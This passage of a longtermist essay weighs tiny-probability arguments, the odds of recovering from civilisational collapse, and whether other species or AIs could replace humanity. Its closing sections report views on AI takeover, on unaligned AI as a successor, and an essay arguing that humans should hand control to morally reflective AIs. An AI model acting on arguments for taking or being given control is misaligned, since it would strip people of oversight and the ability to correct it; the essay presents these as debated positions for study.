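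We may also be missing the considerations that matter most. Greaves and MacAskill imagine that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without thinking of the benefits of science. Greaves and MacAskill say that people can allow for this by including a possibility for everything they have not thought of, and can still rationally act on their best judgement. But a medieval donor who followed this advice could still have paid for forced conversions. The advice would have made his choice reasonable but no more likely to help us.

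A related worry is that people often prefer known odds to unknown ones, and the odds for bednets are much better known. Greaves and MacAskill consider this preference irrational. They add that an altruist who has it should care about uncertainty in how the world goes, not in how much difference she makes. For example, someone might stand to win $100 if a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls is red. If she adds a bet that pays $100 if the ball is black, she is certain to win $100, even though the odds of the added bet are unknown. Pandemic preparation could similarly reduce uncertainty about humanity's survival, although its own effect is uncertain.

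### Tiny probabilities of huge payoffs

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and she accepts. He then offers 100 years with a probability of about 99.8%, and keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

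| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies her expected number of years by almost ten, but after 50,000 trades she is practically certain to die that night. If she ought to accept every trade, she is what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, because she gives up a sure benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a bigger one. If she ought to refuse at some point, she is timid, because no increase in the payoff would make up for a tiny loss of probability. She can avoid both only by denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

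Timidity is harder to defend than it looks. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of switching on and saving 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, but if it switches on, there will be a 1% chance that it malfunctions and saves only 999. The change seems clearly worthwhile. She can repeat it, each time multiplying the main benefit by ten and reducing the number saved in a malfunction by one. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and it saves nobody if it malfunctions. A timid person might say that this machine is no better than the original, although every change seemed to improve it.

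One way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value, as bounded views do. Beckstead and Thomas object that rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would then be trivial if enough good things had already happened in distant galaxies. Another way is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. But ten happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, each very unlikely, so under this rule we might have to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the very best and very worst outcomes, though they think the repaired rule is still implausibly timid. Recklessness is also hard to accept, since a reckless person would prefer the smallest chance of an infinite reward to any finite benefit she could be sure of.

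Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They give the example of choosing between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has 1,000 times the expected value, but it seems at least permissible to save the 1,000 people.

Greaves and MacAskill reply to the charge of fanaticism that the probabilities are not that small for society as a whole. On their 2021 assumptions, spending $1 billion on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People wear helmets and seat belts to reduce risks of about one in a million, roughly the chance of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride or a 500-mile drive, and this isn't considered fanatical. The reply is weaker for an individual. A donor who gives $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe,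 if her effect is proportional to her money. Greaves and MacAskill accept that people who worry about tiny probabilities may find this chance too small to act on, but they trust our judgements about society more than our intuitions about very small numbers.

The estimated size of the future can also depend on tiny probabilities. The main and low estimates of future lives rest on one-in-a-trillion and one-in-a-billion chances of settling space, so a society that ignored every probability below one in a million would have to set both aside. It could still use the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, on which AI safety does far more good than bednets. Petra Kosonen, in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, likewise argues that longtermism can survive ignoring very small probabilities. But the restricted estimate requires civilisation to last about a million years, which is practically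 impossible if the risk stays at 20% per century. A society that ignores tiny probabilities can therefore use this estimate only if there is a reasonable chance that the risk will fall.

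## Whether civilisation could recover from a collapse

The models in the last section mostly treat a catastrophe as the end of humanity. A collapse leaves survivors, so its long-run harm depends on what they and their descendants do afterwards. To avoid a lasting loss, enough people have to live through the first years and keep farming or relearn it. Later generations then have to rebuild industry and create a society that does about as well as ours would have done.

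Let p be the probability that survivors eventually rebuild an industrial civilisation, and let q be what the future would be worth from then on, as a share of what it is worth now. A collapse keeps pq of the future's expected value, so it loses

1 − pq

If p and q are both 0.9, collapse loses 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, or 19%, of the future's value. Extinction loses all of it, unless a successor takes over. Cutting the chance of collapse by about five percentage points is therefore worth as much as cutting the chance of extinction by one point.

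Collapse may still be the greater threat, because it may be more likely than extinction. Suppose each has a 1% chance of happening this century. The expected loss is then 1% of the future's value from extinction and 0.19% from collapse. If collapse is ten times more likely, at 10%, the expected loss from it rises to 1.9%, nearly twice that from extinction. The table shows how much more likely than extinction collapse has to be before it is the greater threat.

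| Chance of rebuilding (p) | Relative value of the rebuilt future (q) | Share of the future lost | Collapse is the greater threat if it is likelier by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1 | 3% | 33 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 55% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 55% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 1.3 |

The formula gives no value to a future in which people survive but never industrialise. This is nearly right if the alternative is a galaxy full of people. But on the restricted estimate of ten billion lives per century on Earth, a permanent farming society with one billion lives per century would still have a tenth as many.

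### How many people would survive

Rodriguez (2020) made the most detailed estimate of the chance that humanity would die out after a collapse, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* She counts civilisation as collapsed when nearly all the world's systems for food, water, power, transport, communication and government fail for more than six months. She asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation, and leaves aside the risks from a second catastrophe or from later centuries of stagnation.

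| Catastrophe | Initial survivors | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 50% of people, with no damage to infrastructure or climate | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| A nuclear war kills 90%, with major damage and a nuclear winter | 800 million | Very unlikely (1% to 10%) |
| A war with nuclear and biological weapons kills 99.99%, with major damage and a nuclear winter | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

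In the pandemic scenario, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, she thinks that stored food would last several billion people between a few months and a year, and that fighting over it would leave 10 to 100 million alive. One commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that halving the population doubles the farmland, fuel and machinery available to each survivor, and that food production takes up only a small part of the modern economy. David Denkenberger, who directs ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, was less confident. He expects that many people in critical industries would stay at home if a disease were on course to kill half the population.

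A nuclear winter would be worse for farming, but not equally bad everywhere. In models of a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and by 5 to 10°C in the Southern Hemisphere. Rodriguez expects farming to remain possible in Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in parts of South America and Central Africa. The cold would last ten years at most. Denkenberger notes that the crops most likely to grow in the cooled tropics are mostly planted far from there, so people would have to move the seeds. He does not expect a nuclear winter to cause extinction, but he thinks the probability is more than negligible.

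Rodriguez is less worried about radiation. She estimates, by rough scaling, that a war with current American and Russian arsenals could contaminate up to 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. Even if billions of people lived on that land, there would still be billions living elsewhere.

Her main argument for survival is that the survivors would be scattered. If there are n groups that each die out independently with probability w, humanity dies out with probability wⁿ. The table applies this to the 800,000 survivors of the worst scenario.

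| Size of each group | Number of groups | If each has an 80% chance of dying out | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 1 in 57 million | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |
| 100,000 | 8 | 17% | 43% | 92% |

Anyone who expects extinction has to believe either that there would be very few groups of survivors or that large groups would almost always fail. Rodriguez thinks a 99% failure rate is too pessimistic for a group of 10,000. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls below a threshold somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000.

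These figures assume that each group's survival is independent of the others', and Rodriguez says that any correlation between groups would raise the probability of extinction above these figures. If there is a 5% chance of something that kills every group, such as a pathogen that persists in the environment, the probability of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are. She thinks it is very hard to describe a catastrophe that would hit the whole world equally, but one of her commenters suggested a future war fought with millions of nuclear weapons, many engineered diseases and billions of drones that hunt down survivors.

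Groups can also be too small to last. Rodriguez uses a minimum of 100 to 1,000 people, and points out that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Baum and colleagues report estimates of the minimum from 150 to 40,000, along with genetic evidence that perhaps 70 people founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas. If the minimum were 40,000, even 800,000 survivors could die out if they lived in scattered villages, because each village would be too small. Survivors could look for other groups. Rodriguez calculates that evenly spread bands of ten would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another band. Fear of disease might stop them from looking, but she doubts that thousands of groups would all keep to themselves for a generation.

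She also expects violence to die down once there is enough food. Several commenters thought this assumed people were too rational, since people also fight out of revenge or because they fear that the other side will strike first. They added that survivors might get weapons of mass destruction working again before they had courts or treaties.

### Whether they could farm

The number of people who could survive after a collapse depends on how they get their food. Hunting and gathering could support perhaps 10 million people worldwide, or 100 million on a more generous estimate, while subsistence farming could support up to about 3 billion.

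Many survivors would already know how to farm. Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers today. The rest would have to learn, and she takes seriously the cases of European explorers who failed to. The Franklin expedition, with over 100 fit and well-equipped men, starved in a part of the Arctic where the Inuit had hunted for thousands of years. But survivors of a collapse would have lighters, knives, plastic sheeting and libraries. Rodriguez checked a bestselling survival handbook and found most of the knowledge that would have saved the explorers. Survivors would also have some time to learn. In the 99.99% scenario, grain stocks would in theory last hundreds of years, so the limit is how soon the food spoils.

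If farming did disappear, it might take a long time to come back. Baum and colleagues note that people have had roughly modern minds for 250,000 to 300,000 years but have farmed for only the last 10,000, during an unusually stable warm period between ice ages. Farming arose in only one of the roughly three warm periods in that time, so they suggest, very tentatively, that a third of such periods are suitable for farming to begin. On that basis, survivors who did not restart farming in the present warm period might wait a few hundred thousand years for another suitable one.

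By warming the climate, human emissions may delay the next ice age by 30,000 to 500,000 years, according to models. This would give survivors a longer warm period, but a hotter world may also have more deserts and more disease. Survivors would inherit crops that thousands of years of breeding have made far more productive than wild plants, but also worn-out soils and depleted deposits of phosphorus, which farmers need for fertiliser. Denkenberger mentions a claim that modern varieties do worse than traditional ones without fertiliser and pesticides. If so, it would be better to save the traditional varieties.

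Baum and colleagues still think survivors would be much more likely to keep or regain farming than to lose it for good. This seems right, because survivors and their descendants would know, from experience or from older relatives, that people can grow crops, which nobody knew for most of the human past.

### Whether they could industrialise again

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that civilisation could recover from a collapse. According to a summary of his chapter on collapse by the video channel A Happier World, a catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave 80 million, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC. But the survivors would have buildings, tools and machines to take apart and copy, as well as most of what people have written down. Some of them would be engineers and chemists. If the deaths were random, about one in a hundred people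 in every profession would survive.

Recoveries from past disasters also give some reason for optimism. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and damaged 90% of its buildings, yet the city regained its population within a decade. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, but Europe's population recovered in two centuries, without much harm to its technology or economy. Rome recovered much more slowly, and its population did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s.

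None of these places had to recover alone. Hiroshima was part of a country with working railways and factories elsewhere, and other societies carried on while Rome shrank. No known collapse has killed more than 20% of the world's population, so we can infer little from these cases about a world in which every city has been devastated as Hiroshima was.

Baum and colleagues are much less optimistic about recovering industry than about recovering farming. The Industrial Revolution happened once, in Britain, and then spread. China, India, Greece and Rome all had advanced farming societies with large trading networks, and none of them industrialised. Economic historians disagree about why Britain did. One explanation is that labour was expensive there while coal and capital were cheap, which made it worth inventing machines. Another is that the Enlightenment produced useful science and Britain's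 institutions let entrepreneurs exploit it. If industrialisation required all these conditions at once, it may have been luck.

A society trying to recover would also find much of the easily accessible coal gone, which MacAskill regards as a serious danger. In the book's notes, he puts the chance of recovering from a catastrophe of this kind at 95% or more with the resources we have now, and below 90% if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. A Happier World concludes that countries should stop burning coal, which they have other reasons to do as well.

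Survivors could find substitutes for some of the fossil fuels and ores we have used up. Rivers will still run, and hydropower plants produce much more energy than they take to build. Miners have dug out the richest metal ores, but the metal is now in cities and landfills, often already made into steel. Reusing it can be difficult, however. Baum and colleagues point out that some medieval forges could not get hot enough to melt iron. Scrap also runs out. If each round of recycling loses 5% of the metal, about half is gone after 14 rounds, and some of the rest rusts before anyone reuses it.

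Baum and colleagues think survivors with farming would be about as likely never to regain industry as to regain it, which is far from MacAskill's 95%. In *Civilisation resilience*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours credits Rodriguez with estimating a 90% to 97% chance of eventual recovery after a catastrophe that kills between 90% and 99.99% of people. Her 2020 study alone cannot support that figure, because it covers only direct extinction and leaves permanent stagnation for later work.

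Part of the disagreement is probably about how quickly rebuilding starts. MacAskill's survivors begin with books, machines and people who remember using them, and could take centuries to get back to where we are. Baum and colleagues also consider survivors who don't rebuild while these remain. After a few thousand years, the books would have rotted and nobody could read what was left, so industry would have to develop more or less as it did in Britain, but with less coal. Recovery looks likely in the first case and perhaps no better than even in the second. If a collapse has an 80% chance of leading to the first case, and the chances of recovery are 95% in the first and 50% in the second, p is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86.

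Recovery also depends on the number of people. In separate papers in *Essays on Longtermism*, Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, and Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, question whether the population would grow back by itself. They argue that populations do not automatically grow as rapidly as they have in the last few centuries. Geruso and Spears add that technological progress depends on population, since fewer people make fewer discoveries. If the 80 million survivors had small families like those in most rich countries today, they might never become numerous enough to support specialised industries. People without contraception or pensions would probably have more children, so this is less worrying just after a collapse than later, when the society has grown comfortable.

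### Whether the rebuilt society would do as well

Even if p is high, q may not be. In a comment on the script by A Happier World, Haydn Belfield summarises the main conclusion of *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk*, his chapter in the collection *How Worlds Collapse*. He thinks extinction after a collapse and a permanent failure to recover are both unlikely, though nobody can rule them out. He is more concerned about which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they could be much worse for later progress than today's.

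There are reasons to share his concern. The people best placed after a collapse might be those with weapons and stored food, including soldiers in bunkers, and they could use both to rule everyone else. A society that had spent generations fighting over land might industrialise with no memory of democracy and long experience of slavery. Technology is also easier to recover than trust, because survivors can build machines from manuals, and those machines would work just as well under a tyranny as in a democracy.

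On the other hand, survivors might remember the catastrophe and take more care with whatever caused it. But Baum and colleagues suggest that people might blame industry itself and refuse to rebuild it, which would lower p even as it made people more careful.

The value of q depends partly on whether our own values are typical of industrial civilisations. If they are, a second attempt would on average turn out about as well as the first, and q would be near 1 as far as values are concerned. A second attempt would probably be worse if we have been lucky, for instance in the spread of democracy and the abolition of legal slavery, and better if we have been unlucky. Nobody knows which is true, because we have only one industrial civilisation to look at. A value of 0.9 is mildly pessimistic, and 0.5 would not be absurd.

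In the formula, q can also be greater than 1. If p is 0.9 and q is 1.2, then pq is 1.08 and a collapse would increase the value of the far future by 8%. Someone who cared only about that total would have to welcome the deaths of billions of people. Although those deaths would be certain, the predicted gain depends on a guess about the values of a society that does not exist.

### What happens if civilisation collapses again

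A society that recovers from collapse would also regain the technology that can destroy it. In a paper on systemic existential risk, David Manheim suggests that a certain kind of complexity makes societies fragile and that this fragility may be inevitable. If so, a rebuilt civilisation could collapse for the same reasons as the old one.

After a collapse, a shortage of resources would matter more than the delay in rebuilding, because a civilisation short of fuel and metal may take longer to get from dangerous technology to whatever makes it safe. If rebuilding takes 10,000 years and the Earth stays habitable for a billion, the delay uses up 0.001% of the time available. At Ord's estimate of natural risk, 1 in 10,000 per century, the chance that an asteroid or volcano wipes out the survivors during those 10,000 years is about 1%, though the risk would be higher for a small population.

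Suppose that an industrial civilisation has to get through 200 dangerous years, with a 1 in 400 chance of collapse in each. Its chance of getting through is 0.9975²⁰⁰, or about 61%. Suppose also that survivors rebuild 90% of the time, that each rebuilt civilisation faces the same odds, and that nothing else threatens them. Humanity then starts with a 94% chance of eventually reaching safety. Just after a collapse, the chance is 85%, a tenth lower than at the start, entirely because survivors might not rebuild.

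Now suppose that scarcity doubles the dangerous period each time.

| Civilisation | Dangerous years | Chance of getting through them |
|---|---|---|
| Ours | 200 | 61% |
| The second | 400 | 37% |
| The third | 800 | 14% |
| The fourth | 1,600 | 2% |

Humanity's overall chance of reaching safety is now 77%, and it falls to 41% after one collapse. The collapse therefore reduces the expected value of the future by about 47%. Survivors are as likely to rebuild as before, so p in the formula is still 0.9, but q drops from 1 to about 0.59. This drop doesn't include any change in values, so worse values would lower q further.

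The doubling is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. The effect could run the other way if each civilisation inherits more knowledge, better crops and more metal above ground. Baum and colleagues expect successive civilisations to be smaller, mainly because of spent fossil fuels, but they say nobody can conclude this with confidence. The effects are unlikely to cancel exactly. Coal can be burned only once, and the usefulness of what we leave behind depends on how soon people recover it.

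### The last 1% of deaths

Parfit's war that kills 99% of people loses a fraction 1 − pq of the far future's value, and going from there to extinction loses the remaining pq. Parfit thought the second step was very much worse. Counting only the far future, it is worse if pq is more than a half. If p and q are equal, each has to be above about 0.71.

If the chance of recovery and the value of the rebuilt future relative to ours are both 0.9, the last step, to extinction, loses 81% of the value and the war before it loses 19%. The last step is then more than four times as bad, so Parfit's "very much" seems fair. With MacAskill's 95% chance of recovery, the last step is the greater loss if the rebuilt future is worth at least 53% as much as ours. If survivors have only a 50% chance of regaining industry, as Baum and colleagues suggest, the last step is the smaller loss unless the rebuilt future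 would be at least as good as ours. In the example where each civilisation takes twice as long as the one before, the two losses are almost equal, at 53% and 47%.

Rodriguez's estimates suggest that, even if Parfit is right, "the last 1%" is too broad. His war leaves 80 million people, a hundred times as many as the 800,000 she thinks fairly likely to avoid extinction. On her best guess, extinction becomes the likelier outcome only when the survivors number in the tens of thousands or fewer, so much of the loss would come from the deaths of the last 0.001% of people. But avoiding extinction is easier than recovering. A population of 80,000 probably could not keep a steelworks and a medical school going, as 80 million could, so some of the future's value may be lost long before the population gets that small.

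## Whether other species or AI could make the future good without us

Human extinction, unlike a collapse, would leave no survivors to rebuild, so a good far future would need other beings to take humanity's place. These could be a new species on Earth, an alien civilisation or an AI.

The futures researcher Tonn (2007), in *Futures sustainability*, asked when human extinction would be no loss to life on Earth. The answer depends on three probabilities:

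- **h**, the chance that humans avoid extinction and last indefinitely
- **r**, the chance that intelligent life evolves again if humans die out
- **s**, the chance that the new species then lasts indefinitely itself

Let h be the chance that humans would make the future good, r the chance that intelligence would evolve again if humans went extinct, and s the chance that the new species would then succeed. Human extinction lowers the chance that intelligent life from Earth succeeds unless r × s is at least as great as h. If h is 60%, r is 50% and s is 60%, for example, extinction halves that chance, from 60% to 30%.

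This treats the new species' success as being as good as ours. If its future would be worth a fraction w of ours, the condition becomes

r × s × w ≥ h

With w at 0.5, the left side falls to 15%, so extinction loses three quarters of the future's expected value.

If the new species is exactly as likely to succeed as we are, s and h cancel out, and the condition becomes r × w ≥ 1. Someone pessimistic about humanity's prospects therefore can't conclude that extinction would be harmless unless she also has a reason to think the next species would do better. If we destroyed ourselves, that would be some evidence that technological species tend to do so.

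Tonn concludes that humans give life on Earth its best chance of surviving. Tonn had earlier assumed, in *Maintaining Earth-Life into the Distant Future*, that intelligence was unlikely to evolve again. Tonn also thinks humans have an obligation to preserve Earth's life after the planet becomes uninhabitable, which no other species could do at present.

### Whether intelligence would evolve again

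Evolution sometimes repeats itself. Big Think describes how white-throated rails from Madagascar settled on the atoll of Aldabra, lost the ability to fly, and died out when the sea covered it. After the water fell, more rails flew over from Madagascar, and their descendants became flightless too. This happened because the parent species was still alive nearby, whereas our closest living relatives are chimpanzees, whose ancestors separated from ours several million years ago.

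The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks human-like intelligence would probably return, because unrelated animals have repeatedly evolved similar features, such as eyes and wings. Crows, dolphins and octopuses have also become clever independently. Stephen Jay Gould, another palaeontologist, thought evolution would turn out entirely differently if it ran again. Ord told Big Think that there is "a much smaller chance than people imagine" of such intelligence evolving again. Clever animals seem to evolve fairly often, but only one lineage has built advanced technology.

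Intelligence could be very unlikely to evolve, even though it evolved here. Only intelligent beings can ask how likely this is, so they will always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if only one planet in a billion produces it.

The physicist Brandon Carter therefore looked at timing instead. In his "hard steps" model, intelligence requires several steps in sequence, such as the origin of life and of complex cells. Each step would typically take far longer than a planet stays habitable, so almost no planet completes them all. On the rare planets that do, the steps are evenly spaced on average, and the habitable time left after the last step is, on average, as long as the gaps between steps. If there are n hard steps, this remaining time averages 1/(n + 1) of the habitable period.

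The Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce humans, and Ord thinks it will be too hot for complex life in about 500 million years. The time left would then be a tenth of the total, which suggests nine hard steps. Beckstead, Singer and Wage say the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years, which would suggest four or five.

In 2021, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues combined the dates of several transitions, including the origins of life, complex cells and intelligence, with very broad assumptions about how long each would normally take. They found that the expected times for these transitions probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. If other planets need similar transitions, intelligent life is extremely rare. They acknowledged that another model could reverse this result if it explained the long waits without rare luck.

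Daniel Mills and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind in 2025. They argue that evolution may have been delayed until the environment changed. Animals need oxygen, for example, and for most of the Earth's history the air contained too little of it. They also doubt that the supposedly hard steps happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a trace, or the first lineage to take it may have prevented others from doing so later.

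Mills and colleagues' argument gives reason for optimism that intelligent life would evolve again, because the oxygen would still be there and humans would no longer be in the way. But it doesn't establish how long that would take.

Even if the hard steps are real, a new species would not have to repeat all of them, since complex cells and animals would survive most catastrophes. The model doesn't identify which steps were hard. If the last hard step was the origin of complex animals, surviving mammals have already passed it. If it was human-level intelligence, another lineage would have to be as lucky as ours.

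Suppose one step remains, with the same chance of happening each year. If it takes T years on average, the chance that it happens within L years is 1 − e^(−L/T). In the table below, the columns showing the share of the future lost assume that there are 500 million habitable years and that a new species is as likely to succeed as humans are.

| Average time for intelligence to evolve again | Chance within 500 million years | Chance within 1 billion years | Share of the future lost if the new species' future is as good as ours | Share lost if it is half as good |
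|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million years | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | 50% |
| 500 million years | 63% | 86% | 37% | 68% |
| 5 billion years | 10% | 18% | 90% | 95% |
| 50 billion years | 1% | 2% | 99% | 99.5% |

Nobody knows which row is right. Humans evolved within about 66 million years of the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs, which might suggest one of the upper rows. But this is a single case, and we could observe it only because humans did evolve.

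The table also leaves out the value lost by waiting. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, as in the earlier calculation about delay, waiting 100 million years loses a tenth of the future. For someone who discounts later welfare at even 0.1% a year, the welfare of a species that evolves 50 million years from now counts for almost nothing.

The chance that intelligence evolves again also depends on what killed us. Suppose an engineered disease has a 1% chance of killing all humans, and an asteroid has a 0.01% chance of doing so. If we count only human extinction, the disease is 100 times as great a threat. But the disease spares other apes, while the asteroid kills every large land animal. If intelligence fails to return 70% of the time after the disease and 95% of the time after the asteroid, the chances of permanently losing intelligence are 0.7% and 0.0095%, so the disease is only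 about 74 times as great a threat.

People could also try to help their successors by leaving records on the Moon, where the records might last long enough for a new species to find them. A warning about engineered diseases would be useful to a civilisation that was about to invent them. Warnings about many other dangers would come too late, because a civilisation that could reach the Moon would already have rockets.

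### Alien civilisations

An alien civilisation might eventually settle the part of space that humans would have used. In Tonn's condition, r is then the chance that one evolves close enough to get there. Aliens would have to go through every step from the origin of life onwards, so if those steps are hard, aliens are much less likely to replace us than a new species on Earth is.

If the steps to civilisation are easy, there may be many civilisations, and human extinction would leave less of space empty. Human survival would also achieve less, because others would already have settled some of the places we might want to go. It is even harder to guess how good an alien future would be than to guess the same about a future built by another mammal, which would at least have evolved to care for its young.

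Most disasters on Earth would leave aliens unharmed, but an AI that spread through space with worthless aims could take other civilisations' resources as well as ours. If aliens are within its reach and their futures would otherwise be good, it could do far more damage than a nuclear war that killed every human.

### When an AI takes over

An AI that displaced humanity would already exist, so it would not need time to evolve. It might also be much harder to destroy than we are. With r and s both close to 1, the loss would depend mostly on w, the value of what the AI did with the future. The AI would also be unlikely to leave the Earth free for another species.

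In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguished whether an AI can suffer or flourish from whether we would be glad to see it achieve its aims, two questions that people easily confuse. If an AI can suffer or flourish, we should care how we treat it, but we may still have no reason to let it control the universe. Christiano thinks its aims matter much more for the long run, because they determine what happens to all the other stars and galaxies.

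Christiano worries that people will ignore this difference, especially if companies design AIs to seem sympathetic. Optimists often compare AIs to children, who grow up to do things their parents never imagined. He thinks comparing them to corporations is just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo could spread through space while maximising some strange goal derived from profit, and it is far from obvious that this would be valuable.

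In *Should The Future Be Human?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses what would make AIs acceptable successors to humans. He would want them to be conscious, and would be more comfortable with many distinct individuals than with something like a hive mind. He also hopes they would have art, science and philosophy. An AI with almost any goal might develop some of these, since even one devoted to making paperclips would need to study physics, but it might have no use for music.

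Christiano calls an AI a good successor if giving it control would be better than a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what people want. If extinction has no value, a good successor's future must be worth more than 90% as much as an aligned AI's. He guessed that finding good successors could recover about a quarter of the value that unaligned AI would lose, but said that more thought could move this figure to zero or above 90%.

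In one of Christiano's arguments that good successors exist, we simulate the evolution of an intelligent species and test whether it would hand its own world to a similar species under the same conditions. If it would, we give it control of ours. If every kind civilisation did this, they would in effect exchange worlds and avoid the risk of extinction from building AI. Christiano admits that the scheme is wildly impractical. It could also fail if a species realised it was being tested and pretended to be kind.

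He still strongly prefers aligned AI, because it keeps choices open. Suppose an unaligned AI would produce a future worth either 100 or 0, with equal probability, and people in control would produce one worth 60. Handing control to the AI now has an expected value of 50. If people keep control and later learn which future the AI would produce, they can hand over control only if that future is worth 100. They then get 100 half the time and 60 the other half, for an average of 80.

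Keeping control of AIs is morally problematic if they can suffer. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if we create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep humanity safe without mistreating them. Some reasonable precautions against a dangerous machine, such as confining it and rewriting its preferences, would be terrible things to do to a person.

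### Whether unaligned AI would do as well as humans

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, doubts that total utilitarians have much reason to prefer aligned AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave a planet without a civilisation, but an unaligned AI would probably build one of its own. Barnett thinks people who apply Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste to AI often treat these outcomes as equivalent.

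He first argues that unaligned AIs could well be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived over 530 million years ago, so consciousness may arise fairly easily in complex minds. Many theories of consciousness also don't require biology. An AI might want something as arbitrary as paperclips and still enjoy getting them, just as a person can enjoy getting a luxury watch.

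Barnett then argues that humans are not especially likely to pursue total utilitarian goals. Few people want to fill the universe with happy beings. The animals people breed in the greatest numbers are raised for food, and most people would rather preserve wild habitats than use the land to support as much happiness as possible. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. Unaligned AIs would probably learn many moral concepts from human writing, so they might care about conscious experience at least as much as we do.

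Critics replied that most of the value in the future could come from the few who deliberately try to create it. If people spent 1% of their resources on making lives as good as possible, and this produced 1,000 times as much welfare per unit of resources as ordinary economic activity, that 1% would produce about ten times as much welfare as the other 99%. Humans could therefore do much better than AIs even if only a few humans were utilitarian, provided that no AIs were.

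Barnett answered that an AI that makes itself extremely happy for selfish reasons creates as much value as one that makes another AI happy. This is true on the total view, but a selfish being has no obvious reason to create billions of others. AIs might still become very numerous for economic reasons, and the comparison would then depend on how pleasant their work is. An AI indifferent to suffering could build workers that felt pain or fear if this made them more efficient, which could make w negative. Factory farms suggest that people might allow this too.

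Another reply used a simple model with a million possible sets of values. Human society holds 1,000 of them, including utilitarianism, and gives each an equal share of resources, so utilitarianism gets a thousandth. An AI society also holds 1,000 sets, but these are drawn at random from the million. Utilitarianism has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being among them, so its expected share is a millionth.

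The model shows why people usually do better by their own values if they stay in control. But it assumes that AIs would pick their values at random, which Barnett denies. If learning from human writing gave AIs a 50% chance of including utilitarianism among their values, the human advantage would fall from 1,000-fold to twofold.

Barnett also pointed out that the next generation of humans will replace us and have different values. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, and few people think such changes in values are a reason to stop having children. His critic replied that future people will share much more of our background than AIs will, so their values will probably be closer to ours. That seems right for the next few generations but is less clear for people living a million years from now.

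Barnett makes a reasonable case that a future run by unaligned AI would not be worthless. He doesn't show that it would be worth nearly as much as ours, and he says himself that the considerations point both ways. He also rejects the argument for keeping our options open, because it assumes that humans would choose well. In the earlier example, if people would refuse to hand over control even to an AI they knew was better, keeping control would be worth 60 instead of 80. Its advantage over handing over control at once, which is worth 50, would shrink from 30 to 10.

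Barnett still thinks human extinction would be bad, mainly because everyone alive would die, and he supports alignment work for their sake. He is less sympathetic to long pauses in AI development because they would make living people wait for cures and greater wealth.

### Handing over on purpose

The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further than Christiano in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought. The essay argues that people should eventually give control of most important decisions to AIs, but only to those that try to discover what is good and revise their values as they learn.

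One reason is that such AIs could be kinder and wiser than people, and fast enough to deal with crises that develop too quickly for us. Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that good advice would be enough. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give most of their money away, rarely change what they do. Voters would probably ignore an AI that told them wild animals' suffering was a moral emergency.

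The essay compares three futures. In the best, AIs discover the true moral theory and act on it. In the second, there is no such theory, and AIs find a compromise between reasonable human values. In the third, nobody guides the future by any moral view, which is what Bentham's Bulldog expects if humans stay in charge. The author guesses that the compromise has less than 10% of the value of the best future, and that the unguided future has less than 10% of the value of the compromise.

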